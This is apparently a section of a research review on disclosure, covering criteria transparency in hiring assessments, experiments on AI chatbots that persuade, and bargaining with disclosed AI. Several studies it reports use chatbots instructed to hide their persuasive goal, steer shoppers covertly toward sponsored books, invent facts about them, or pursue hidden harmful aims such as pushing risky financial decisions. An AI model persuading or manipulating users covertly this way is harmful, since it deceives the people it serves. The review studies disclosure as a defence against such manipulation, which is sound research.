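In these experiments, the researchers mainly varied identity disclosure. Research on criteria disclosure is older, and most of it comes from assessment centers, where candidates spend a day on exercises such as group discussions while trained observers rate them. The assessors are human, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. But unlike the AI experiments, these studies include a later or separate measure of performance to compare with the scores.

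*Transparency of Assessment Centers* (Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2016) reports on a simulated assessment center for 194 employed people who would soon be applying for new jobs. Candidates gave two presentations and took part in two group discussions. Before each exercise, one group of candidates received a list of the qualities being rated, with examples of the behavior observers wanted to see, such as working in a systematic and well-ordered way for planning. The other group received no list. Supervisors also rated how well the candidates did their current jobs.

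The correlation between the scores and the supervisors' ratings was 0.24 when the criteria were hidden and 0.08 when they were revealed. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but this does not show that the two differ significantly, and the paper's test of the difference has a weakness.

Ingold and colleagues calculated separate correlations for five qualities: analytical skill, planning, persuasiveness, consideration for others and presentation skill. Four of the five correlations were higher when the criteria were hidden. They ran a paired t-test on the five pairs of correlations and found a significant difference (t = 2.86 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.045).

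This test treats the five qualities as independent evidence, but the same candidates, observers and supervisors produced all five correlations in each group. If the hidden-criteria group happened to include a few people who impressed both their observers and their supervisors, several of its correlations would rise together. The test shows that the drop was fairly consistent across qualities, but not whether a new set of candidates would produce the same drop.

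The difference between the two overall correlations, 0.24 and 0.08, is not statistically significant. Fisher's transformation (the inverse hyperbolic tangent) converts them to 0.245 and 0.080, a difference of 0.165. Some supervisors did not reply, which leaves about 88 people in each group, so the standard error of the difference is √(1/85 + 1/85), or about 0.153. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z ≈ 1.1, or p ≈ 0.28. If revealing the criteria had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. A study would need about 580 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 0.24 to 0.08.

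Assignment was not random either, because candidates joined a group according to when they were available, and the researchers switched the condition after every second weekend. Neither candidates nor observers knew the purpose of the study, and the groups were similar in age, intelligence and work experience.

The same study has a statistically stronger result about self-promotion. Candidates in both groups reported promoting themselves about equally. Those who reported more self-promotion had better ratings from their supervisors when the criteria were hidden (a correlation of 0.24) but worse ratings when the criteria were revealed (−0.20). A direct test of this difference gave p = 0.003. Ingold and colleagues suggest that people who know the criteria tailor what they say about themselves to fit them, so their self-promotion no longer resembles how they behave at work.

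Average scores were the same in both groups, so an employer that checked only whether scores rose after it published its criteria would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Studies in which revealing criteria helped or did no harm

Telling candidates the criteria can improve an assessment's construct validity, the extent to which it measures the qualities it is supposed to measure. One sign of construct validity is that candidates who do well on a quality such as sensitivity in one exercise tend to do well on it in another. Kolk, Born and van der Flier (2003), in *The Transparent Assessment Centre*, studied 690 real job applicants at a Dutch consultancy, 297 of whom received a handout explaining the criteria. Ratings of similar qualities in different exercises correlated 0.31 for applicants who had the handout and 0.22 for those who did not. The two groups did not differ in their average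 ratings or in how agitated they felt.

Kolk and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment with 149 students and found no such improvement. They suggest that the students may have lacked the experience to act on the information. Neither study measured job performance, so a more consistent measurement could still have predicted it less accurately.

Klehe, König and colleagues (2008), in *Transparency in Structured Interviews*, compared interview scores with a separate measure of performance. Their 269 participants were training for job interviews. In one group, interviewers said which quality each question assessed, for instance "The following question addresses leadership". This group scored higher on planning, leadership and cooperation, and the ratings clearly separated the three qualities only in this group.

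To test whether interview ratings still predicted performance, Klehe and colleagues had participants complete two group discussions and a scheduling task before the interview. The ratings correlated 0.24 on average with performance on these tasks when the criteria were hidden and 0.22 when they were revealed, so revealing the criteria does not seem to have made the ratings less predictive.

This result conflicts with Ingold and colleagues' less than it may appear to. With 110 people in one group and 159 in the other, a true drop of 0.16 would be well within the margin of error. The tasks were also part of another assessment rather than a job, and participants again joined groups according to their availability. Together, the two studies are compatible with either a moderate loss of criterion validity or none.

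Scores rose in the interviews but not in the assessment centers. Klehe and colleagues had expected a larger effect in interviews, because an interviewee only has to describe good leadership, while a candidate in a group discussion has to show it. Most AI interviews ask people to describe what they have done or would do, so publishing the criteria may raise scores there too. If all applicants receive the same information, their ranking need not change. Klehe and colleagues are more worried about well-known employers that reuse an interview, because its criteria will leak to only some later applicants.

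### Why hidden criteria reward good guessers

A candidate facing hidden criteria has to work out what the assessor wants and then do it. Suppose a group discussion is meant to measure cooperation. Someone who thinks it measures assertiveness may argue hard and get a low mark, though she could have cooperated well. In *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011) call the skill she lacked the "ability to identify criteria".

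Researchers measure how well candidates can tell what is being assessed by asking them after each exercise what they think the observers were rating. Trained raters then score how closely the answers match the real criteria, from 0 to 3. People differ widely, and in the studies Kleinmann and colleagues review, those who guessed better also received better ratings (correlations of 0.23 to 0.49). Klehe and colleagues hid the criteria from interviewees and afterwards gave them a list of eight possible qualities. The interviewees recognized planning questions only 54% of the time, leadership questions 42% and cooperation questions 37%.

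A test may work partly because it rewards people who correctly guess its criteria. Few managers tell new employees everything they will be judged on, so people who can work it out may also do better in the job. Ingold and colleagues cite an assessment-center study by Jansen and others in which better guessers also had better ratings from their supervisors. Once the researchers statistically controlled for this ability, the assessment center no longer predicted job performance. If an employer reveals the criteria, its test no longer measures this ability.

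There are two reasons to be cautious about using this to defend secrecy in AI assessment. First, Kleinmann and colleagues list books, coaching and conversations with other candidates among the things that help people guess the criteria, so hidden criteria can reward having the right friends as well as reading a situation correctly. Second, guessing what a manager values is useful in most jobs, but knowing that an AI scores only a transcript is useful for getting past that AI and probably says little about whether someone would be a good nurse or event planner.

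### Would stating the criteria correct wrong guesses?

A notice that mentions only the AI leaves people believing that it rewards analytical thinking. That belief may be right for some systems, but when it is wrong, applicants hide the qualities the employer is looking for. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), an article for managers that the American Association for Physician Leadership republished, Goergen and colleagues advise employers to say what their AI evaluates so that candidates don't have to guess. Their experiments support this advice only indirectly, because they changed people's beliefs through writing exercises rather than by describing a real scoring system.

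Abel and colleagues used a single sentence to tell an extra group of unpaid volunteers, truthfully, that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable their messages were. Volunteers who knew only that an AI would evaluate them were 9.5 percentage points less likely than those with human evaluators to think that emotional language and anecdotes mattered most. Those who also knew the criteria were 22 points more likely to think so.

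Correcting volunteers' belief about the AI's criteria did not make them try harder. They spent no more time on their messages, and they still thought the AI was less fair and less able to recognize good work. Abel and colleagues conclude that people doubt a machine can judge sympathy, whatever its instructions. Their main outcomes do not show whether volunteers who knew the criteria wrote more emotional messages.

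Telling people the criteria seems able to correct mistaken beliefs about an AI, but it may also help them tailor their answers. The level of detail probably matters. Ingold and colleagues gave participants examples of good behavior before every exercise, and they predict that naming the qualities once at the start would reduce validity less. For an AI interview, that would mean telling applicants that the AI scores teamwork and planning from their words alone, without listing the phrases that earn points. This would correct the most damaging wrong guesses, though none of these studies tested whether it also preserves validity.

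### What the designs can say about timing

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to early or late notice. Kolk and colleagues came closest with their students, who all did two exercises in the morning without knowing the criteria. One group then learned the criteria before the afternoon exercises, and the other did not. The experiment therefore compared learning the criteria halfway through with not learning them during the assessment.

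The studies of hidden criteria give some idea of what later notice would do, at least the first time an employer uses a test, because people who receive the criteria only after the decision also have to perform without them. The studies of telling people that an AI will assess them are a weaker guide to later notice. Goergen, Almog and Abel and their colleagues all compared an announced AI with an announced human, whereas applicants who learn about the AI only afterwards can't be sure during the assessment which to expect.

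In most of these studies, people learned about the assessor or the criteria only shortly before they began. Ingold and colleagues gave both groups the same time to prepare. The results therefore apply better to a notice on the opening screen than to one sent a week ahead.

A firm that already uses AI-led interviews could run the missing experiment. It would randomly assign applicants to learn about the AI a week before the interview, on the opening screen or after the hiring decision, and later compare their interview scores with their performance at work. It would have to ignore the AI's scores when hiring so that it could also see how low scorers perform. To protect the group told last, the firm would also need to offer everyone a human assessor and accommodations without saying whether an AI was involved.

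## Experiments on persuasion: warnings before and revelations after

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to stop it changing their minds, but warning them beforehand that it is trying to persuade them can halve its effect, at least on political opinions. There is less evidence about telling people afterwards, and most of it comes from debriefings at the end of experiments. Debriefing lowers people's opinion of the AI's advice, but few people reverse a choice they have already made, and it is unclear how far their beliefs return to where they started.

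### Disclosing identity and disclosing purpose

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested both kinds of disclosure in one experiment. They had 1,500 British adults rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI about it. Each person got one of 60 policies on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

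A third of participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, identifying the chatbot as an AI. The rest saw the same card with added text disclosing the chatbot's purpose. The text said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would not admit this during the conversation. The card also quoted the instructions, and the banner repeated the purpose throughout the chat.

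Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI label, and 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the purpose disclosure. The disclosure reduced the increase by an estimated 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). The label's estimated effect was 0.1 points (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.1), so any real effect was small.

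The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabeled group even remembered a label they had never seen. In the pass-mark model, announcing an AI matters only if people doubted that there was one, and the same seems to be true here. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires chatbot providers to inform users that they are dealing with an AI, which may have little effect when users already know.

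Most people had not known the purpose. Those who read about it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, reported arguing back more in their heads, and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for the campaign, which gives a campaign good reason not to disclose its purpose voluntarily.

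The purpose disclosure combined several facts, including that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. That fact alone could make people suspicious, and an open campaign would have no such instruction to reveal. A plain notice that the chatbot is arguing for a policy might therefore have less effect. The banner also stayed on screen throughout the chat, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a single notice beforehand would have.

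The experiment also could not show who would have declined to talk. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat before they could continue the survey, and anyone who left would presumably have lost their payment. Of the 1,025 people who reached a card, only 15 left before the chat began. Ten of them had seen the purpose disclosure and five had seen only the label, numbers too small to support a conclusion. In a real campaign people can ignore the message or close the window, so purpose disclosure might reduce the chatbot's audience as well as its effect on those who stay. Telephone sales are a better test of this because customers can hang up.

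### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

People usually recognize a chatbot, but a written message gives them fewer clues. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. About 95% of those who saw the AI label thought that an AI was the author, compared with 31% of those who saw no label.

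The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by an estimated 0.1 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0. Since the label convinced about 64 more people in every hundred that an AI was the author, even a loss of 1.7 points across the whole group would mean a loss of only about 2.7 points for each person it convinced. So an identity label may do little even when it tells people something new. (The label did call the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust, and the results reflect American attitudes in 2024.)

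Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. Their 955 participants each held a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts reject, and a chatbot argued against it with facts and evidence. Some participants expected to talk to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, and whether people expected an AI or an expert made no significant difference. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

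Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, their 554 participants' belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell more when they thought they were talking to a human. If so, disclosing that a chatbot is an AI may make a health service less persuasive. In both experiments, a chatbot could still weaken conspiracy beliefs when people thought it was an AI.

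Labels on AI-generated images have a clearer effect. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labeling a post reduced people's belief in the claim its image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is likely because a photograph is evidence that something happened only if it is real, while readers can judge an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it.

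A warning about motives can also make people reject good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. People who had first read that the chatbot was politically biased were harder to persuade, so the warning protected opinions that were probably wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also instructed their chatbot to argue from evidence, and they did not test whether people who resisted it ended up with more accurate views. Halving a chatbot's influence gives people more control over what they believe, but it does not always leave them better informed.

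### A shopping warning that changed little

Purpose disclosure seems to have worked less well in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The software chose a random fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

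Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and others talked to a chatbot. In one chatbot group, sponsored books simply came first. In three others, the chatbot was instructed to steer people toward them. One of these three groups was warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In another, the chatbot was also instructed to steer people without their noticing.

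| | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book before debriefing | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search page, sponsored books first** | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| **Chatbot, sponsored books first** | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| **Chatbot that persuades** | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| **Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and labels** | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| **Chatbot that persuades subtly** | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

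*The last two columns cover everyone in each group, whether or not their book was sponsored.*

The persuading chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page. The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The interval around this estimate runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the warning may have had a larger effect than estimated, or none. The comparison is also weakened because the warned group was tested in a second study, a few weeks after the unwarned group.

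Chance accounts for about 20 of the 61 points in the unwarned group, which leaves 41 for the chatbot's influence. The warning removed about 14% of that influence, or 37% at the most favorable end of the interval. In the policy experiment, the purpose disclosure removed a little over half of the influence.

The two disclosures differed in how much they revealed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could read the instructions behind the chatbot's arguments. The shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote some books, but probably not how. When Salvi and colleagues analyzed the conversations, they found that the chatbot often added caveats to books that were not sponsored, or described them in a flat and perfunctory way. These two habits predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. A "Sponsored" label is a reason to discount praise for the labeled book,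 but it gives shoppers no reason to ask why the chatbot was so lukewarm about the others. (The analysis shows an association. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random.)

The kind of choice may matter too. Someone who opposes a policy has a reason to resist a chatbot that supports it, while someone looking for a novel may not care that a publisher paid for the recommendation. Many people also didn't take the warning to be about the chatbot's behavior. Only 40% of those who received it reported any bias or steering, compared with 22% of those who had no warning. Without notice, most people would therefore never have known there was something to complain about.

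### What people did once they knew

After choosing a book, each shopper could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and offered the same choice again. In the main persuasion group, the share who kept their book fell from 37.6% before this debriefing to 32.4% after it.

The fall was only 5 percentage points partly because nearly two-thirds of the 404 people in the group had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. About 152 had kept their book. After the debriefing, 26 of them gave it up, while 5 people who had taken the dollar asked for their book back. Most people stuck with their original choice, but about one in six of those who had kept their book changed their minds, or one in seven after subtracting those who switched the other way.

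These figures probably understate the effect on people who had picked a sponsored book, since the others had less reason to reconsider. If sponsored books made up 61% of those kept, as they did of those chosen, about 93 people had kept one. Even if all 26 people who gave up their book were among these 93, 72% of the 93 did not give theirs up.

The 72% who kept their book after the debriefing would not necessarily have chosen it without the chatbot, because they could exchange it only for a dollar, not for another book. A reader who would have preferred a thriller that the chatbot talked down might still like her sponsored novel better than a dollar. She would keep the novel and be counted as satisfied. For later notice to undo the chatbot's influence, a shop would have to let her choose again from the catalog.

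Among people who had received the warning and seen the labels, the share keeping their book also fell by 5 points after the debriefing. The drop should have been smaller if the warning had told them everything that mattered. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people found the debriefing's full explanation more informative than the labels. In the search group, which had no chatbot, the share fell by only 1.2 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

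### Learning during the conversation or after it

A notice can still help after the persuasion has begun. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. About half used DISARM, an interface that interrupts the chat after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also marks manipulative replies, including those from before the notice, and lets people look up the tactic and the hidden aim behind it. The others used an ordinary chat window.

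On a 100-point scale, people without the disclosures moved 15.3 points toward the belief that the chatbot was pushing, while people with them moved 3.3 points. Three persuasive replies had evidently not fixed people's views, perhaps because people could reread those replies with the tactics marked and could still argue back. But the disclosures continued for the rest of the chat, so the result doesn't show what effect the first notice had by itself.

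An ordinary company or regulator would also struggle to provide such disclosures. DISARM took its information from the chatbot's own plans. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

At the end, the researchers told both groups about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. This was new to the people who had used the ordinary window. Their new ratings can be compared with those the DISARM group gave before its debriefing.

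| Rating of the advice, from 1 to 7 | Ordinary chat, before debriefing | Ordinary chat, after debriefing | DISARM, before debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 |
| **Well-rounded** | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 |
| **Helpful** | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 |
| **Biased** | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| **Plan to act on some of it** | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 |

On these ratings, learning about the aim afterwards had most of the effect of learning about it during the conversation. For accuracy, it closed 85% of the gap between the groups, and the remaining difference of 0.17 is about one standard error, so it could well be chance. For people's plans to act on the advice, it closed about 60% of the gap, and the remaining difference of 0.40 is about 2.3 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. Later notice may be better at changing what people think of advice than at stopping them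 from following it.

This comparison comes close to a test of timing, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups. But the groups received different information, since DISARM pointed out individual tactics as they appeared. More importantly, Smith and colleagues did not ask people about the original belief again after the debriefing. Someone who had moved 15 points may have moved all the way back, or may have kept believing the advice even after deciding it was biased.

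None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to receive the same disclosure of purpose either before or after an AI conversation and then measured everyone's beliefs. Such an experiment would directly test whether telling people afterward can replace a warning.

Smith and colleagues found little sign that people lose more trust in AI if they discover the manipulation only at the end. By the end of the study, both groups were less inclined to think that AI assistants are honest about their intentions. The DISARM group also became less inclined to believe that such assistants have their users' best interests in mind, with the average rating falling from 4.61 to 4.18 on a seven-point scale, while the other group's rating hardly changed. Repeated warnings about one manipulative chatbot may make people warier of all chatbots, including honest ones.

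### Opinions of the persuader and changes of mind

Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that poor ratings mean persuasion has failed. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size and had instructions to adapt its arguments to these data. The researchers disclosed the sensing only after the second conversation.

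Participants' average ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness, adjusted for whether the sensing was on, fell from 2.84 and 3.24 out of 7 in the two conversations before the disclosure to 1.96 and 2.12 in the two after it. Yet their opinions moved toward the chatbot's position about as much after the disclosure as before.

The disclosure always came at the midpoint, so its effect can't be cleanly separated from the effect of conversation order. People may have rated the later conversations lower because they were tired of arguing or had used up the topics that interested them most. Wei and colleagues found a sudden drop at the midpoint and no steady decline, which fits an effect of disclosure but doesn't rule out the alternatives. With only 24 people, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate change in how far opinions moved.

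The disclosure also differed from a debriefing. It came after the first two conversations but before the last two, so it was partly advance notice, and the researchers did not ask people to reconsider the opinions they had discussed earlier. It explained the chatbot's method rather than its purpose, which was obvious from the start because the chatbot openly took the other side. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". That may be why the disclosure gave people a reason to dislike the chatbot but did not help them answer its arguments.

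### Why a warning may work better than an explanation

Psychologists studied such warnings long before chatbots existed. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about how others try to influence them. When people recognize a tactic, they read the message differently. For example, they may take a salesperson's compliment as part of the pitch rather than as a friendly remark. Research on forewarning, which means telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them, has found that it often makes them scrutinize the message and resist it.

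The effects in the AI experiments were roughly as large as one would expect from this older work. Smith and colleagues planned their study around a 2010 meta-analysis in which John Banas and Stephen Rains estimated that forewarning and related techniques produced resistance of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. The effect was 0.50 for DISARM and 0.25 for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's purpose disclosure.

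Someone warned that a message is meant to persuade her can object to each claim as she reads it. Someone who learns this afterwards has to remember the claims, decide which to doubt, and undo the conclusions she drew from them. Suppose a chatbot convinces her that a new tax would create jobs, and she then decides that her town should support it and that its opponents are careless. Learning that the chatbot worked for a campaign gives her a reason to doubt the claim about jobs, but it does not automatically remove the two opinions she formed because of that claim.

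In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores had nothing to do with performance, students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how false impressions can persist, reduced this difference much more. This fits the shopping experiment, in which a full explanation affected even people who had already seen the labels.

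Any effect of telling people afterward may also fade. In the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember its content but forget their reason for doubting it, or no longer connect the two. Someone who reads a striking statistic and then learns that it came from a lobbyist may dismiss it at first, but a month later may remember only the statistic. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that this effect was stronger when people received the reason for doubt after the message rather than before it.

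A debriefing could therefore seem to work on the day but have little effect a month later. The shopping and DISARM experiments measured people's reactions in a single session, so they don't show whether this happens. The benefit of an advance warning might fade too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured opinions right after the chat, so their results don't show whether it lasts.

### When correcting afterwards works best

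Nadia Brashier and colleagues found in 2021 that the best time to correct a news headline was after people had read it. Participants read true and false headlines, and a tag marked each as true or false just before the headline, with it, or just after. A week later, people who had seen the tags after the headlines misjudged about a quarter fewer headlines than people who had seen no tags. Tags shown before or with the headlines reduced mistakes by less than a tenth.

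The two kinds of notice contain different information, so this result does not necessarily contradict the research on forewarning. A tag labels a particular claim as true or false. For someone who has just read the headline and formed an impression of it, the tag serves as feedback, which people tend to remember. A purpose disclosure gives people a reason to be careful but does not identify which claims are wrong, so it is most useful while they can still examine the claims.

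The findings of Brashier and colleagues are therefore a reason to correct false claims afterwards, but not to withhold the chatbot's purpose until then. Someone who learns only after a chat that the bot was trying to persuade her has missed the chance to argue back, and still doesn't know which of its claims to reject. Later notice would help her more if it included specific corrections. In the shopping experiment, for instance, the chatbots occasionally invented facts about sponsored books. A shop could not correct these before the chat, but afterwards it could check the transcript, tell the customer that a book never won the prize the chatbot mentioned, and let her choose again.

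## Experiments on bargaining and cooperation with a disclosed AI

People who know they are dealing with an AI usually cooperate with it less than they would with a person, and offer it less money. In the persuasion experiments, labeling who wrote an argument had almost no effect, probably because people can judge an argument without knowing its source. Identity matters more in bargaining because the other party takes part of the money.

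### The transparency–efficiency tradeoff

The standard test of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting always earns a player more points in a single round, but two players who keep defecting end up with fewer points than two who cooperate.

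In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with the same partner. Half played with another person and half with a bot running S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and lied to the rest, so they could separate the effect of what people were told from the effect of how the partner played.

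People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. Telling people their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. If the label had the same effect for bot and human partners, these averages imply roughly the following rates.

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 46% | 36% |
| **Partner was a bot** | 51% | 41% |

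Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did, while bots labeled as bots got less. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this the transparency–efficiency tradeoff.

Cooperation with bots stayed roughly constant over fifty rounds, so experience did not remove the penalty. The honestly labeled bots eventually matched humans only because cooperation between humans declined. The researchers also told 190 other people that they were playing with a bot and that people do better when they treat it like a human, but this advice made no difference.

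The label had no detectable effect in the first round, before people had seen their partner's moves. It had an effect in the second and third rounds, even after allowing for the partner's earlier moves. People may therefore have started out fairly open-minded and then responded less generously to the same behavior. The bot may have made this worse, because S++ lowers its target payoff when it keeps getting less, and it lowered the target further with people who knew it was a bot. A lower target makes S++ less likely to seek mutual cooperation, so a few early defections could have had lasting effects.

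### People who carried the AI label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three. Each group played ten rounds, dividing 12 points in each. Any two players could agree on a division, with or without the third. The points lost value every second, so delay hurt everyone. Each player's screen labeled the two opponents as Human or AI, but all the players were human, and none of them knew their own label.

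When players labeled Human faced one opponent labeled Human and one labeled AI, their opening offers averaged 3.33 points to the first and 2.39 to the second. Players labeled AI also offered more to the opponent labeled Human, averaging 3.23 points compared with 2.58 to the one labeled AI.

In groups with both labels, people labeled AI earned about 18% less per round than people labeled Human. They were included in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for people labeled Human, but this difference explains only 29% of the earnings gap. The rest came from smaller payoffs when they were included, and they earned less even when all three players accepted the deal.

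The earnings gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds. But players labeled Human offered more to opponents with the same label, and that extra amount grew by about half a point between the first round and the last.

Other experiments suggest that the penalty can fade or disappear. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which people chose their partners. Disclosure at first made them less likely to pick bots, but they gradually came to pick bots more often than humans. These players could compare partners and switch to a better one, unlike the players in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment. In the group-bargaining game, the "AI" players were ordinary people, so nobody had a reason to prefer them after playing with them.

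*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that AI agents that acted fairly in games allowing communication could overcome people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that people in Japan cooperated with AI as much as with humans, while Americans cooperated with it less.

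### Prejudice, or nobody to be fair to

When people treat a disclosed AI worse than they would a person, it could be a prejudice that leaves both sides with less money. It could also be reasonable, because a program doesn't need money and can't be hurt by an unequal split. Which explanation fits depends partly on who receives the AI's winnings. For example, in one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an AI that always cooperates, a player earns more by defecting, and this leaves another person with less only if someone receives the AI's winnings.

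| | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Her points** | 5 | 8 |
| **The AI's points** | 5 | 1 |
| **Total for people, if someone collects the AI's points** | 10 | 9 |
| **Total for people, if nobody does** | 5 | 8 |

If nobody collects the AI's points, a player who defects against it gains 3 points and no person loses any. If someone does collect them, she still gains 3, but that person loses 4. Repeated play also gives her a selfish reason to cooperate, because a bot like S++ will punish her and they may both end up defecting, which earns her only 3 points a round. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

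*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested how much sharing depends on who receives the money. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money, one better for themselves and one that shared more with their partner. They chose to share 30% of the time with a human and about 24% with a machine whose earnings went to a person. The rate was 13% when the machine kept the money, 9% when nobody received it, and 14% when participants weren't told what happened to it.

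Naming a human beneficiary therefore closed about 60% of the gap between a human and a machine presented without explanation. The remaining 6 points are more consistent with prejudice, although von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a machine intermediary may make the beneficiary feel more distant.

When people weren't told who got the machine's money, they seem to have believed what suited them. Afterwards, 42% said that nobody got it, compared with 18% of outsiders who read the same instructions but had no money to divide. Of the 160 earlier studies that von Schenk and colleagues examined, 132 had left this information out, so much of the older evidence is consistent with both readings. A company's notice should probably also say whom the AI represents, because a customer who reads only that she is bargaining with an AI may find it convenient to assume that nobody loses when she pushes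 harder.

People sometimes cooperate less and offer less when an AI makes the other side's decisions, even if a human receives the payoffs. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who received the resulting payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, people cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT decided for the other person and 56% when that person decided. In an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing, offers averaged 4.53 out of 10 when ChatGPT would respond and 4.81 when a human would.

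Godazgar and colleagues also found a similar earnings gap whether they described the AI as independent (16 pence a round) or as acting for a person (15 pence). But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that describing the AI as acting for a person cut the gap by about half.

Who receives an AI's earnings may matter more when people respond to its offers than when they make offers to it. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people bargained live over how to divide 100 points with either a person or GPT-5.4. Opening offers averaged 41.7 points to humans and 38.2 to the AI, and they hardly changed when the AI's earnings could go to another participant. But acceptance of the AI's unequal opening offers rose from 86% to 97.6%. This is weak evidence of concern for the other participant, because the researchers told people only that their own payment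 might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may have accepted because they thought they would benefit themselves.

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally treated algorithms and humans alike but gave up more money when a human received the algorithm's earnings.

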